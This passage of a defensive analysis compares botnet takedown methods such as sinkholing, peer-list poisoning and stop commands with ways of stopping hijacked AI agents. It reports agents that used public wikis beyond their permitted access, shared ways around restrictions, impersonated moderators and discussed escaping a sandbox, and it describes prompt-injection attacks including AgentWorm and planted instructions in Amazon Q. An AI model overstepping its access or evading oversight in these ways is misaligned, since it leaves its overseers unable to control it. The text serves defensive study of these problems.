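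A ratio well above 1 suggests that the defenders missed a lot. The researchers calculated it separately for related domains that known malware had used and for those that only had a poor reputation.

| Takedown | Ratio for names used by malicious software | Ratio for names with a poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

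Nadji and colleagues judged the Kelihos takedown largely successful because lookups of the seized domain names stopped at once. But the software had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions of Kelihos soon appeared.

The Zeus takedown seems nearly complete by the measure in the first column and seriously incomplete by the one in the second. Microsoft had also sinkholed domains that were not in the court order, and appeared to compete with another group's sinkhole for some of them. The security companies had no shared record of who was sinkholing which domains.

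The 3322.org case is the clearest failure. The domain had a great many subdomains, some of them malicious. The court gave Microsoft control of the whole domain, and Microsoft sinkholed the subdomains it considered malicious and answered lookups for the rest as usual. Its list of malicious subdomains was far too short, so it ended up providing reliable name service to many that were probably part of botnets.

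The ratios are estimates because a poor reputation doesn't prove that a name belongs to the botnet in question, and the number of lookups only roughly indicates the number of infected machines. The 3322.org result is more convincing than the other two because both measures support the same conclusion.

### When defenders lose the names again

Even a complete seizure lasts only as long as someone maintains it. Alowaisheq and colleagues studied six years of DNS records to see what happened to domains after a takedown. The most serious lapse they found involved the Conficker Working Group.

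The group had directed about 212,000 Conficker domains to three name servers, each with its own domain name. The registrations of those three names expired in February 2011, and various buyers registered them. The group had moved some of the Conficker domains to new sinkholes, but 88,392 still pointed to the old servers. In July 2018 the new owners still controlled about 30,000 Conficker domains, all ending in .info.

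It isn't clear what the new owners did with the traffic. One of them set up new addresses under at least one of the Conficker domains, and another may have been a university researcher. They probably couldn't have given the bots orders, because Conficker required a signature, but they could have seen the IP addresses of any infected machines that connected.

The FBI had a similar problem with carders.org. It had stopped using a commercial name service for the domain, but the registry's records still pointed to that service. Alowaisheq and colleagues opened their own account with the service and were able to direct the domain to their server. The registry put a hold on the domain after they reported the problem.

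Many seized domains go back on sale. Of the domains that defenders had taken down in the previous ten months, 7,148 (14%) were available to buy, even though machines are often still infected that soon after a takedown. Microsoft kept domains for three years on average and registrars for about one, and no industry-wide rule sets how long to keep them.

There is less evidence that criminals buy these domains back. Alowaisheq and colleagues confirmed only two cases, an illegal pharmacy and a hacking group's site, and neither was a botnet's C2 domain. But their test was strict, and old copies of most of the suspicious websites were unavailable.

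### Agents that report to the controller's own server

Some hijacked agents depend on a domain name, as Mariposa's bots did. In the Agent Commander demonstration, for example, the agents checked in with the attacker's server. If such a server has a domain name, a court or registrar can redirect the name to a sinkhole. If the agents use a numerical address instead, defenders need help from the company that hosts the server.

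The domain name may be easier to find for an agent than for a botnet. The agent's standing instruction is in ordinary language and has to include where to check in, so an investigator with access to the agent's memory or settings may be able to read the name there. With Torpig and Conficker, analysts had to reverse-engineer the malware.

The sinkhole would record when agents checked in and from which IP addresses. If an agent such as OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, the address leads to an internet provider that can identify the customer, as with an ordinary bot. An assistant that runs on a company's servers normally sends its requests from those servers, so thousands of victims could appear as a handful of addresses, the reverse of the Torpig problem. Only the company could match the requests to its users.

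The count would also be less reliable over time. Torpig's bots reported every 20 minutes, but hijacked agents sometimes ignore or forget their orders. An agent that stops contacting the sinkhole may still have the attacker's instruction in its memory. Other agents may never contact the sinkhole but still spread the attack. In the AgentWorm tests, some agents refused the harmful task but passed on the planted text.

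Defenders cannot tell from a sinkhole where an agent first picked up the text that hijacked it, so the page or document containing that text could keep hijacking other agents after the seizure. The redirected requests may also contain stolen files or messages, which the defenders would have to protect, as the Torpig researchers did.

Replying to agents is harder than replying to bots because an agent may interpret any text the sinkhole returns, including an error message, which makes the effect of a reply hard to predict. The Torpig researchers knew exactly what their acknowledgement would do when a bot received it.

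This makes an expired sinkhole more dangerous too. Whoever bought the Conficker names still lacked the key needed to give orders, but an agent instructed to follow whatever it finds at a certain address doesn't require a key. If the defenders let the name lapse, its next owner could take over every agent that still has the instruction, so the defenders would need to keep the name until operators have cleaned the agents.

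### Orders on a site that millions of people use

Domain seizure helps little when the orders are in a public post, like the GitHub issues in Rehberger's 2024 ChatGPT demonstration. Seizing GitHub's domain to remove a few sentences would cut off millions of programmers.

Microsoft's solution for 3322.org would not work for GitHub issues. Microsoft could separate malicious subdomains from harmless ones because each had its own DNS entry. GitHub's public issues all share one domain name, and the DNS has no record of individual pages, so a registrar cannot redirect one issue without redirecting the whole site.

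A sinkhole would show nothing in this case, because the agents' requests would still go to the real site. GitHub has records of those requests, but the records also include visits from ordinary readers and search engines. An investigator would need GitHub's help to see the records, and then a way to tell the hijacked agents from the other visitors.

Seizing the domain that receives the stolen data may also be impractical. The data went to a large cloud company in the ChatGPT demonstration and back through GitHub in Comment and Control. Seizing either domain would have affected lawful users.

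Some attacks use both kinds of channel. An agent may pick up its first instruction on a public site and then check in with the controller's own server. Seizing the server's domain can stop the later orders. A seizure can also cut off an ordinary bot that a hijacked agent has installed. The sinkhole would then show an infected computer, but not that an agent had installed the bot. A technician might therefore remove the bot and leave the agent able to install another.

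## Removing the text from the sites that carry it

When a controller puts orders in a public post, the host (the company or person who runs the site) can delete that post or close the account, which is more precise than having a court seize the domain. The host's terms of use normally let it do this without a court order, but it first has to find out which post or account carries the orders.

### Orders in public posts before language models

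Controllers used other people's websites in this way long before AI agents could read them. In August 2009, Jose Nazario, a researcher at the security company Arbor Networks, found a botnet that took its orders from a Twitter account. The posts looked like random characters, but the bots decoded them into links to more malicious software. Twitter suspended the account.

Suspending the account could end this channel because the bots looked for that particular account and only Twitter could decide what appeared there. The controller could open another account in minutes but could not tell the bots about it through Twitter. Twitter also didn't need to understand the orders, because an analyst with a copy of the bot software could show which account the bots read. Suspending an account that posted only scrambled text would affect few ordinary readers. But Nazario also found a matching account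 on Jaiku, a similar site, which Twitter could not suspend.

VPNFilter, malicious software that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices by May 2018, hid the address of its controller's server in pictures on Photobucket, a photo-sharing site. Infected devices looked for these pictures first. The pictures would have looked ordinary to anyone browsing the site, but Photobucket removed them once it knew which ones they were.

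The devices then turned to a backup domain, which the FBI seized that month. The FBI asked owners to restart their routers, which wiped the most harmful parts of the software but left the part that looked for orders. Restarted devices therefore contacted the FBI's server and revealed their IP addresses. Cisco researchers found that a device could also wait for the controller to contact it directly, so the controller still had a way to reach devices after the seizure.

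### The German wiki incident

The fullest public record of a host trying to delete text that agents were using comes from DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers whose pages visitors can edit. By 2026 it was nearly dormant, with 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on DseWiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki itself. OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own.

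These agents had no hostile controller, but the moderator's job was much like trying to close a C2 channel, because the agents were reading the text and replacing it as it disappeared.

Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI gave the agents a timed task of looking up facts online and meant them to read the web without posting to it. The agents found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

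The agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May, leaving lists of useful links. The moderator noticed nine days later, on 2 June, and began deleting what looked like spam. On 16 June the agents began messaging one another directly and activity jumped. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports about 13,000 edits over the next week.

By 19 June the agents had noticed the deletions and were making backup pages that they expected to last longer. On 21 June, IP addresses related to OpenAI visited the wiki for the first time. The edits stopped the next day, after the agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. They resumed only on 1 and 2 July, and Willison describes those edits as being on a different topic.

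According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents signed their messages with 3,700 different names, and some impersonated the site's moderators. The moderator therefore could not stop the messages by closing an account, as Twitter had in 2009, and readers could not safely assume that a notice on the wiki came from the people running it.

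### One page deleted for every four created

Business Today reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day at the height of the activity, while the agents created about 400. At those rates the number of pages grew by

400 − 100 = 300 a day

The moderator deleted pages one at a time in the evenings and would have had to work four times as fast just to stop the total from rising.

The dates in this account are not quite consistent. Business Today applies the rates to the five days after 19 June, which would leave 1,500 extra pages, but also reports that the edits stopped on 22 June. Three days at the same rates would leave about 900.

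Von Arx and colleagues counted edits, not pages. The 13,000 edits in the busiest week come to about 1,860 a day, or between four and five for each of the 400 new pages, which is plausible for pages where agents were answering one another. The edit count is compatible with the page count but cannot confirm it, because agents also edited existing pages.

If the rates held for the whole week from 16 to 22 June, the agents created 2,800 pages and the moderator deleted 700, leaving 2,100. Clearing those at 100 a day would take three weeks, but the clean-up went on for five weeks after the agents stopped. The moderator must have slowed down or had more than 2,100 pages to delete. Pages from before 16 June and from the July burst may explain part of the difference.

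The rates are therefore rough, but the agents were clearly creating pages faster than the moderator was deleting them. Even at twice the reported speed, the moderator would have deleted only half as many pages as the agents were creating.

### What ended the activity

Deletion probably didn't stop the agents, because they were still creating pages faster than the moderator could remove them and had already begun to work around the clean-up. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI found the message board and intervened. Their main evidence is that the activity collapsed a day after the first visits from addresses related to the company.

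Better evidence that the agents stopped at their source comes from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined its public records in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Agents had sent the service thousands of requests, many of them aimed at the same data sources that interested the agents on the wiki. These requests and the edits to DseWiki collapsed on the same day, although DseWiki's moderator had no influence over urlquery.net.

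Either a deliberate shutdown by OpenAI or the scheduled end of a task would explain both collapses. The visits to the wiki make a shutdown more likely, though they don't show what the visitors did afterwards. These visits peaked on 26 June, four days after the edits had stopped, when 33 addresses related to OpenAI appeared. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not disclose in its public statement when it learned of the activity. There is strong evidence that the activity ended where the agents were running, and good but circumstantial evidence that OpenAI ended it on purpose.

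Not all of the activity stopped for good. Besides the July burst on the wiki, Cable and colleagues found similar requests on urlquery.net as late as 16 September. They could not establish that the same agents were responsible.

Deleting a separate message board inside OpenAI's systems also failed to keep agents apart, according to an account of a company debrief that expertium quoted on the forum LessWrong.

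### The same messages on other sites

DseWiki was one of many sites the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, began finding other sites within hours of the first report. He gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases the other agents had used.

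Investigators' totals differ. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) lists at least 12 more sites, and the volunteers Axios interviewed had counted 14. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) gives one investigator's count as 18 and that of Von Arx's group as 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to agreed on more than ten.

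Most of these sites held only a few posts, and Axios reports that volunteers had not traced most of them to any company. A chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher received nearly 30 edits between May and July. Text-sharing sites carried more than 100 messages about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Investigators also found traces on game wikis, two personal websites in Poland, and link shorteners run by two universities.

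Many investigators identified the sites by finding the same strings of data that the agents had left on DseWiki. Clearing DseWiki completely would therefore have left some of the material elsewhere. Each host could see only the edits on its own site, and 30 strange edits to a chemistry wiki look like ordinary spam. Someone who can see all the sites has to connect them and then contact each host.

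Von Arx and colleagues discovered the activity in late August, two months after it had largely stopped. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who provides space and software for six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. A warning to Leitner could have covered all six sites. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that companies should have to disclose activity of this kind. Hosts would then at least know what to look for.

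### Sites with staff and sites without

A small site may have nobody to receive a warning. The owners of the chemistry wiki, the Polish websites and several other affected sites did not answer messages from Satter and Seetharaman. According to Business Today, DseWiki did have an active moderator, who spent tens of hours on the clean-up.

Wikipedia has far more people to do this work. Its volunteers check changes, and its rules require anyone running an automated editing program to disclose it and get approval. Gizmodo reports that volunteers banned one AI agent over its owner's objections. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated OpenAI's agents and found attempted edits that had never been published. Some agents had also left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found no sign that they had used its sites to coordinate.

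Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation was concerned about how much effort the investigation took and said that many sites lack the staff or money to conduct one. The foundation asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. This would help hosts manage agents from companies that comply, but a criminal running agents independently would have no reason to label them.

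### How quickly code hosts and registries act

Sites that distribute software have more experience of removing malicious material. Package registries are public stores of ready-made code for programmers, and similar registries supply add-ons for AI agents. Neither kind controls internet names, as domain registries do. Staff at package and add-on registries can withdraw a package for everyone at once, so the main question is how many people download it before it is removed.

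In August 2025 attackers published false versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, on npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. The false versions used AI coding assistants already on victims' computers to search for passwords and other secrets. By Nx's timeline, npm removed them about four hours after the first one appeared. In February 2026 a false version of the Cline coding assistant was available for about eight hours.

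The malicious code in the Nx packages had published the stolen data on GitHub under the victims' own accounts, so removing the packages did not remove the data. The security company Wiz estimated that the data stayed public for about eight hours before GitHub disabled the pages. Closing the accounts, which worked for Twitter in 2009, would have punished the victims.

A month later a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud began infecting npm packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 of them and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the program. A second version appeared in November, and Wiz found stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub projects. Blocking known traces helps against exact copies but protects less once an attacker changes the code.

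Instructions in ordinary language can be harder for a registry to catch. In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling it to delete files and cloud data. Amazon published the release on 17 July, heard from outside researchers on 23 July and issued a clean version the next day. The company said a formatting error had kept the instructions from working. They went unreported for six days, compared with hours for Nx and Cline, though users also had less reason to complain about instructions that didn't work.

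In February 2026 the company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined in OpenClaw's registry were malicious. OpenClaw began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that compares files with known malicious software, but warned that the scan would not reliably detect a skill that gave an agent harmful instructions written in plain language.

Withdrawing a package from a registry protects later users, but even a fast withdrawal does not remove copies people have already downloaded. Someone still has to find and clean the computers that installed it.

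### Recognising an order in ordinary prose

DseWiki's moderator could recognise the agents' posts without knowing their purpose, because the agents created hundreds of pages a day on a site that normally gets two edits a year. A single GitHub issue, like the ones that carried orders in Rehberger's ChatGPT demonstration, would not attract attention. It might be a polite paragraph with no link or code, and it works as an order only if an agent elsewhere has already been told to act on it.

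Searching for suspicious phrases produces false alarms, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they searched the web. A host that automatically deleted every match would also delete explanations of prompt injection. A search would also miss orders that look like ordinary requests.

A host may learn more from a page's traffic than from its wording. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of visits to one campus news link, and Kenneth DeGraff, one of the investigators Nolan interviewed, connected those visits to the agents. An obscure page that suddenly attracts so many automated visitors is worth checking, whatever it contains. Traffic would not reveal a few agents that each check a popular page once a day, and many small sites keep poor records or have nobody to read them.

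If a host cannot identify the posts, it can restrict posting for everyone. Locking DseWiki against new edits would have inconvenienced very few people, but locking a busy wiki would stop its volunteers from working, and turning off issues on a software project would prevent users from reporting bugs. These restrictions would do less damage than if the authorities seized the whole domain, but they would affect the same lawful users.

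The host is therefore a useful place to intervene when an investigator can name the exact post or account, as an analyst could with the 2009 botnet. An investigator may find it named in a hijacked agent's saved instructions. The investigator then has to ask the host to keep a private copy of the post and its visitor records before deleting anything. Von Arx and colleagues could reconstruct most of the deleted pages on DseWiki only because the wiki had kept its edit history. That history also left the deleted text available to anyone who looked for it, so a host that wants to cut agents off must also close public access to old versions.

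## Poisoning peer-to-peer botnets and sending them stop commands

Defenders can seize a domain or delete a post to stop orders that come from a place a third party controls. A peer-to-peer botnet has no such place, because the infected machines pass orders to one another. Defenders usually disrupt one by joining it and corrupting the machines' lists of contacts, which is called peer-list poisoning. Sometimes they can instead take over the channel that carries a botnet's orders and use it to tell the bots to stop.

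### How infected machines keep in touch

Each bot stores the addresses of other bots in a peer list. The list soon goes out of date because people switch off their computers, remove the malware or get new IP addresses, so bots regularly exchange entries.

Kelihos was a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared in late 2010 and mainly sent spam. Kaspersky Lab, a security company that helped disable it in 2011, found that each bot started with up to 176 peer addresses written into its software and could store 500. When two bots connected, each sent the other up to 250 addresses, so a new address could spread through the network without a central directory.

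Most infected computers are behind a home or office router that blocks incoming connections. In Kelihos, these bots got their orders by contacting the few bots that accepted connections, about 10% of the total according to FBI agent Peterson (2017) in *Application for a Search Warrant*. The controllers had servers, but bots reached them only through other bots. If defenders had seized all the servers, the controllers could have announced new servers through the remaining bots.

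### The botnet as a graph

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2013 study of the peer-to-peer botnets then active, describe each network as a directed graph

G = (V, E)

where V is the set of bots and E is the set of links between them. A link (u, v) means that bot u has bot v on its peer list. Links run in one direction because v may not have u on its own list. Some bots in V accept connections, some can only make them, and some are offline but still on other bots' lists. The more lists a bot is on, the more influence it has over what spreads.

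Bots in a peer-to-peer botnet have to cooperate with other bots to get their orders, but they cannot verify one another's identity because that would require a central authority. A defender can therefore pose as a bot. Rossow and colleagues divide the possible attacks into those that gather intelligence about the machines and those that disrupt the links between them.

#### Counting the machines

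To find the bots, defenders can crawl the network by requesting the peer lists of a few known bots, contacting the bots on those lists, and repeating the process. A crawler misses bots that are on nobody's list and cannot check those behind routers. Defenders can also use a sensor, a computer they add to many peer lists so that bots contact it.

In November 2012 Rossow and colleagues compared a crawler with a sensor over 24 hours. On the larger of two Sality botnets, the crawler found 22,351 IP addresses and the sensor recorded 912,090, about 41 times as many. The difference was much smaller for the ZeroAccess botnet because its bots also list machines behind routers.

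Sensors can overcount bots, though, when they count IP addresses. Each bot in the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking details, had its own identifier. The sensor recorded 193,495 IP addresses for Zeus but only about 140,000 identifiers. Much of the difference arose because bots' addresses changed, as they had with Torpig.

#### Splitting and redirecting a ten-machine network

To see how disruption works, suppose a botnet has ten bots, all of which accept connections. Each has three others on its list, making 30 entries in total. Bots 1 to 5 list only one another, as do bots 6 to 10, except that bots 5 and 6 list each other. An order released at any bot eventually reaches all ten.

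If defenders replace those two entries with dead addresses, they split the network, and an order released at bot 1 reaches only five machines. But the controller can reach the other half by releasing the same order at bot 6. To block orders completely by splitting the network, the defenders would have to isolate every bot.

Defenders can instead replace all 30 entries in each bot's peer list with the address of a sinkhole, a server they control. Every bot then contacts only that server, so the peer-to-peer network becomes a centralised one.

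Suppose bot 8 was switched off during the poisoning, with bots 6, 7 and 9 on its list. When its owner turns it back on, bot 8 contacts bot 7 and sends it the addresses of bots 6 and 9, and the old network begins to grow back. The defenders therefore have to keep the sinkhole running and keep spreading its address until the machines that were off have come back online.

Rossow and colleagues generally prefer sinkholing a botnet to splitting it. A sinkhole records which machines are infected and lets defenders change their approach later, while a completely split network is almost impossible for anyone to reach again. However, controllers can easily identify and attack a sinkhole.

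### Which botnets resisted

Rossow and colleagues tested prototype attacks on the four peer-to-peer botnet families active in late 2012. They judged Kelihos and ZeroAccess vulnerable to sinkholing, and Zeus and Sality highly resilient.

| Botnet | What happened when defenders tried to change peer lists | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Bots accepted an entirely new list at once | Domain names |
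| ZeroAccess | Bots accepted new entries but often replaced them within seconds, so defenders had to keep sending them | None |
| Zeus | Bots blocked addresses that contacted them too often | Fixed addresses, then 1,000 generated domain names a week |
| Sality | Bots kept contacts that had a record of correct replies | None |

Sality's bots came closest to checking whether their contacts were genuine. Each bot gave its contacts a reputation, which rose with every correct reply and fell with every wrong one. The researchers' sinkholes earned good reputations by following the protocol exactly, but this did not remove real bots with good reputations from a bot's contacts. Sality was still running when the US-led operation disrupted it in 2026.

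A botnet's age is a poor indicator of how well it can resist a takedown. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-surviving peer-to-peer botnets in the study, although it was fairly easy to sinkhole. It may have lasted because nobody had made a sustained attempt to stop it.

### Poisoning Kelihos

Defenders disrupted successive versions of Kelihos by poisoning its peer lists. In September 2011, Kaspersky Lab began spreading the address of its own machine, a sinkhole, through the network, and that address soon became the most common entry on the bots' lists. Kaspersky also distributed a false list of the servers that issued orders. Within days, it had counted 49,007 IP addresses at the sinkhole.

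Kelihos also had backup domain names for bots that could not reach any contact. Microsoft had these domains taken out of service. In seven months of monitoring, Kaspersky Lab had never recorded its test bot using them, because at least one contact had always answered. A working sinkhole also kept bots from using the backup domains, because they could still reach the sinkhole.

Kaspersky Lab knew how Kelihos updated itself and could in theory have sent the bots an update that removed the infection. It decided not to because doing so would have been illegal in most countries.

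By early 2012, the botnet had a new version with new encryption and signing keys. Kaspersky Lab's *Botnet Shutdown Success Story* describes a second operation, which the company began on 21 March with CrowdStrike, Dell SecureWorks and the Honeynet Project. The new keys protected the controllers' orders but didn't secure the process that determined which machines each bot contacted. After six days, more than 116,000 bots had connected to the sinkhole.

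The controllers released another version of their software within hours. According to Dark Reading's *Deja Vu*, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike thought they would have needed to release it within 10 to 15 minutes to prevent the takeover. The controllers abandoned the network's command servers after two days, according to the Honeynet Project's *Kelihos.B/Hlux.B botnet takedown* (2012).

Kelihos kept returning in new versions, and in April 2017 the FBI acted against a version that had infected between 25,000 and 100,000 computers. This time police also arrested the alleged controller, Peter Levashov. The FBI had a warrant under a court rule that was changed four months earlier to let one judge authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts.

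Peterson set out the limits of the operation for the court. The FBI would exchange messages with the bots as if it were one of them, but would send them only the address of its sinkhole, not commands or the addresses of infected computers. The sinkhole would record IP addresses so that internet providers could warn their customers, but would not collect the contents of any computer. A separate court order redirected the backup domains.

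The FBI asked for 30 days because computers that were switched off, like bot 8 in the example, might not reconnect for weeks. It also asked to delay telling the computers' owners, because the controllers could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours if they heard of the plan. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports 50,541 infections at the sinkhole soon after the operation began. The work took longer than the first 30 days, and the FBI applied for another warrant in August.

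### GameOver Zeus and its backup domains

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, also called GameOver Zeus, was harder to stop because its bots had a more effective backup. Rossow and colleagues found that a bot that had received no update for seven days would try a set of fixed addresses and, if these failed, domain names from a list of 1,000 that its software generated each week. The controllers needed only one of these names to start giving bots real contacts again.

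In *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown*, Andriesse (2018) describes his and other researchers' attempts to take down a peer-to-peer botnet. They began poisoning its peer lists on 27 April 2012. On 10 May the controllers flooded the sinkholes with traffic and released an update that blocked several ranges of addresses. The researchers kept contact with about 20% of the bots.

A second attempt drew about 97% of the bots to sinkholes, but the effect didn't last because the controllers could still send orders and collect stolen data through the generated domain names. A defender looking only at the peer network would have thought the takedown nearly complete.

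On 30 May 2014 an international operation attacked both parts at once. Researchers poisoned the peer lists and interfered with the bots that relayed data to the controllers, while the FBI took over the generated domains and the controllers' servers. Police and companies in more than ten countries took part. Andriesse recalls that a leak by a security company almost ruined the plan.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers, while Andriesse puts the peer-to-peer network at 200,000. The department also announced charges against the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev. Andriesse's slides list arrests as part of the operation, but the announcement mentions none.

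In a later update, the department reported that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the authorities' server. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, according to Help Net Security's *DoJ provides update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker disruption*. The controllers had therefore lost nearly all the active bots, even though more than two-thirds of the computers were still infected.

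### Coreflood and the stop command

In the Kelihos and GameOver Zeus operations, the authorities cut bots off from their controllers but did not send them commands. They did send commands in the April 2011 operation against Coreflood, an older botnet that stole passwords and took its orders from central servers.

US authorities seized five of these servers and many domain names on 12 April, and a court allowed them to run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server for orders, the server replied with Coreflood's own command for the software to stop running. The command did not remove the software, so whenever the computer restarted, the software started again, contacted the server and received the same command.

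The Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) measures the effect by the number of contacts per day. Between 13 and 22 April, daily contacts fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad. They are only a rough guide to the number of infected computers, because one computer may restart several times a day and another not at all.

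The authorities did not send the stop command to foreign computers, so something else must have caused most of the fall abroad. The department says that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which let antivirus companies catch up with it, and that owners were learning of the infection. The command may partly explain the faster fall in the United States, but the FBI had also warned more victims there.

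The stop command gave victims time to repair their computers. At one hospital network, where about 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected, staff could make repairs without also having to stop an ongoing theft of data. The authorities planned to send a separate command to uninstall Coreflood, but only to identified victims who had agreed in writing.

### Why signed orders block this method

The Coreflood operation worked because the bots did not check who sent a command. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that the botnet was quite old and that many newer ones checked the sender.

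Botnet controllers have used digital signatures to make bots reject forged commands. The controller creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in every bot. The controller uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of each order, and the bot uses the public key to check that the signature matches the order. If anyone changes the order, the check fails. An analyst who takes a bot apart can find the public key but can't use it to sign new orders.

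Encryption alone does not stop defenders from forging orders. Nearly all the botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied encrypted their messages, but analysts could recover the method and keys from the bots' software. Signatures were more effective, and by November 2012 every active peer-to-peer botnet in the study used them. Some would still accept an old signed order, so a defender might resend one but could not write a new one.

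Kelihos's controllers signed their orders, but defenders still disrupted the botnet by poisoning its peer lists. Poisoning a peer list changes where a bot looks for orders, so defenders don't need to forge a signature. Signing orders therefore blocks stop commands from defenders but doesn't necessarily prevent peer-list poisoning.

### Emotet and the removal update

Police may still be able to send orders to a botnet if they capture the servers its controllers use. Rossow and colleagues raised this possibility in 2013. In January 2021, police in several countries did something similar with Emotet, which spread through email and installed other criminals' software, including ransomware.

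Emotet's bots contacted a first tier of hacked web servers about every 15 minutes. Those servers passed messages to two further tiers that the controllers rented. According to an FBI affidavit, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), foreign police gained access to servers in the rented tiers and replaced the malicious software on them with their own file. Bots downloaded this file as a routine update. It changed their encryption keys and replaced their list of servers with servers run by police, so the controllers could no longer reach the bots.

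The file also contained a routine to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed it for the security company Malwarebytes, suggest that the three-month delay gave system administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. This mattered because the file did not remove anything else that Emotet had installed. Europol confirmed that Germany's federal police led the removal, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

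Police had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By 19 February, only about 2,000 US computers had received the file. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the worldwide total in April at roughly one million. These figures cover different dates and places, so they do not give a reliable success rate, but they show that a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server before police could send it the file.

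Sending even a harmless order to someone else's computer is controversial. According to Andriesse, Dutch police received a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for invading privacy, after they took over the Bredolab botnet in 2010. In the Emotet case, the FBI sought a warrant even though foreign police had placed the file on a server overseas.

### What carries over to AI agents

These operations relied on three conditions: defenders had worked out the protocol, the bots all behaved the same way, and the bots had weak checks on who was contacting them. Agents that exchange ordinary text also have weak checks, but they only partly meet the other two conditions.

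Hijacked agents have no fixed peer list to poison. OpenAI's agents on DseWiki met at shared pages, so a graph of their network would connect agents to pages. A host can remove all of a page's connections by deleting the page, but an agent can find another page by searching or following a link it has never stored. The closest equivalent to a peer list is a saved instruction to check a particular address. If that address uses a domain name, defenders can seize the name.

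In the AgentWorm tests, planted text spread through a chat channel the agents shared. An operator could cut an agent off from such a channel, but this would also stop any legitimate work the agent did there.

Agents are also harder to count because they have no peer list. A Sality bot gives out its contacts when another machine requests them in the right format, which makes crawling possible. The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents had to search the web for repeated names and phrases, so they could find agents that posted but not agents that only read.

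Defenders can often read an agent's orders without reverse-engineering anything, but they cannot be sure how the agent will respond to orders they send. The stop command had a fixed meaning in Coreflood's software. But agents run on different models with different instructions, and the AgentWorm attack worked about twice as often on one model as on another.

A stop instruction is text that defenders place where a hostile or hijacked agent will read it, to make the agent stop. Its success will probably vary too, so researchers need to test it on many models. Stopping some of the agents may not end an outbreak. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the infection persisted even when operators kept cleaning half of the infected agents. A stop instruction would do less than this cleaning if it left the planted text in an agent's settings.

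An agent usually cannot check who wrote an order, so a defender may be able to stop it without the controller's private key. Defenders can no longer do this with most botnets. But the controller can restart the agent by writing to it again. The authorities avoided this problem with Coreflood by seizing the controllers' servers before sending the stop command. If an agent reads its orders from a public page, defenders would need the page's host to keep everyone else from posting.

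Coreflood's stop command affected only Coreflood, and the owner could keep using the computer, but a stop instruction to an agent could interrupt legitimate work it does for its operator. The FBI could also limit the Coreflood command to computers in the United States and ask identified victims for consent to remove the software, but a defender who posts a stop instruction on a public page cannot know whose agents will read it or whether anyone has hijacked them.

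## Writing stop instructions for agents to read

Defenders don't need a secret key to write a stop instruction, but an agent may read it and continue anyway. Written instructions can replace a captured command channel, like the one used against Coreflood, only if agents usually obey them and defenders can get them to the right agents.

### How KILLBENCH tests a stop instruction

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark for stopping a harmful web-browsing agent using only text on the pages it visits. A 2026 revision uses newer models.

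The agents work in a closed environment with seven websites, on tasks from eight scenarios. Five scenarios come from an earlier benchmark, SafeArena, and cover biased content, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation. Lee and colleagues added three milder ones: collecting people's contact details, writing socially divisive material and scanning a site for security weaknesses. Models often refuse a plainly harmful request before they open any page, so the researchers disguised each of 55 requests in ten well-known ways, for a total of 550.

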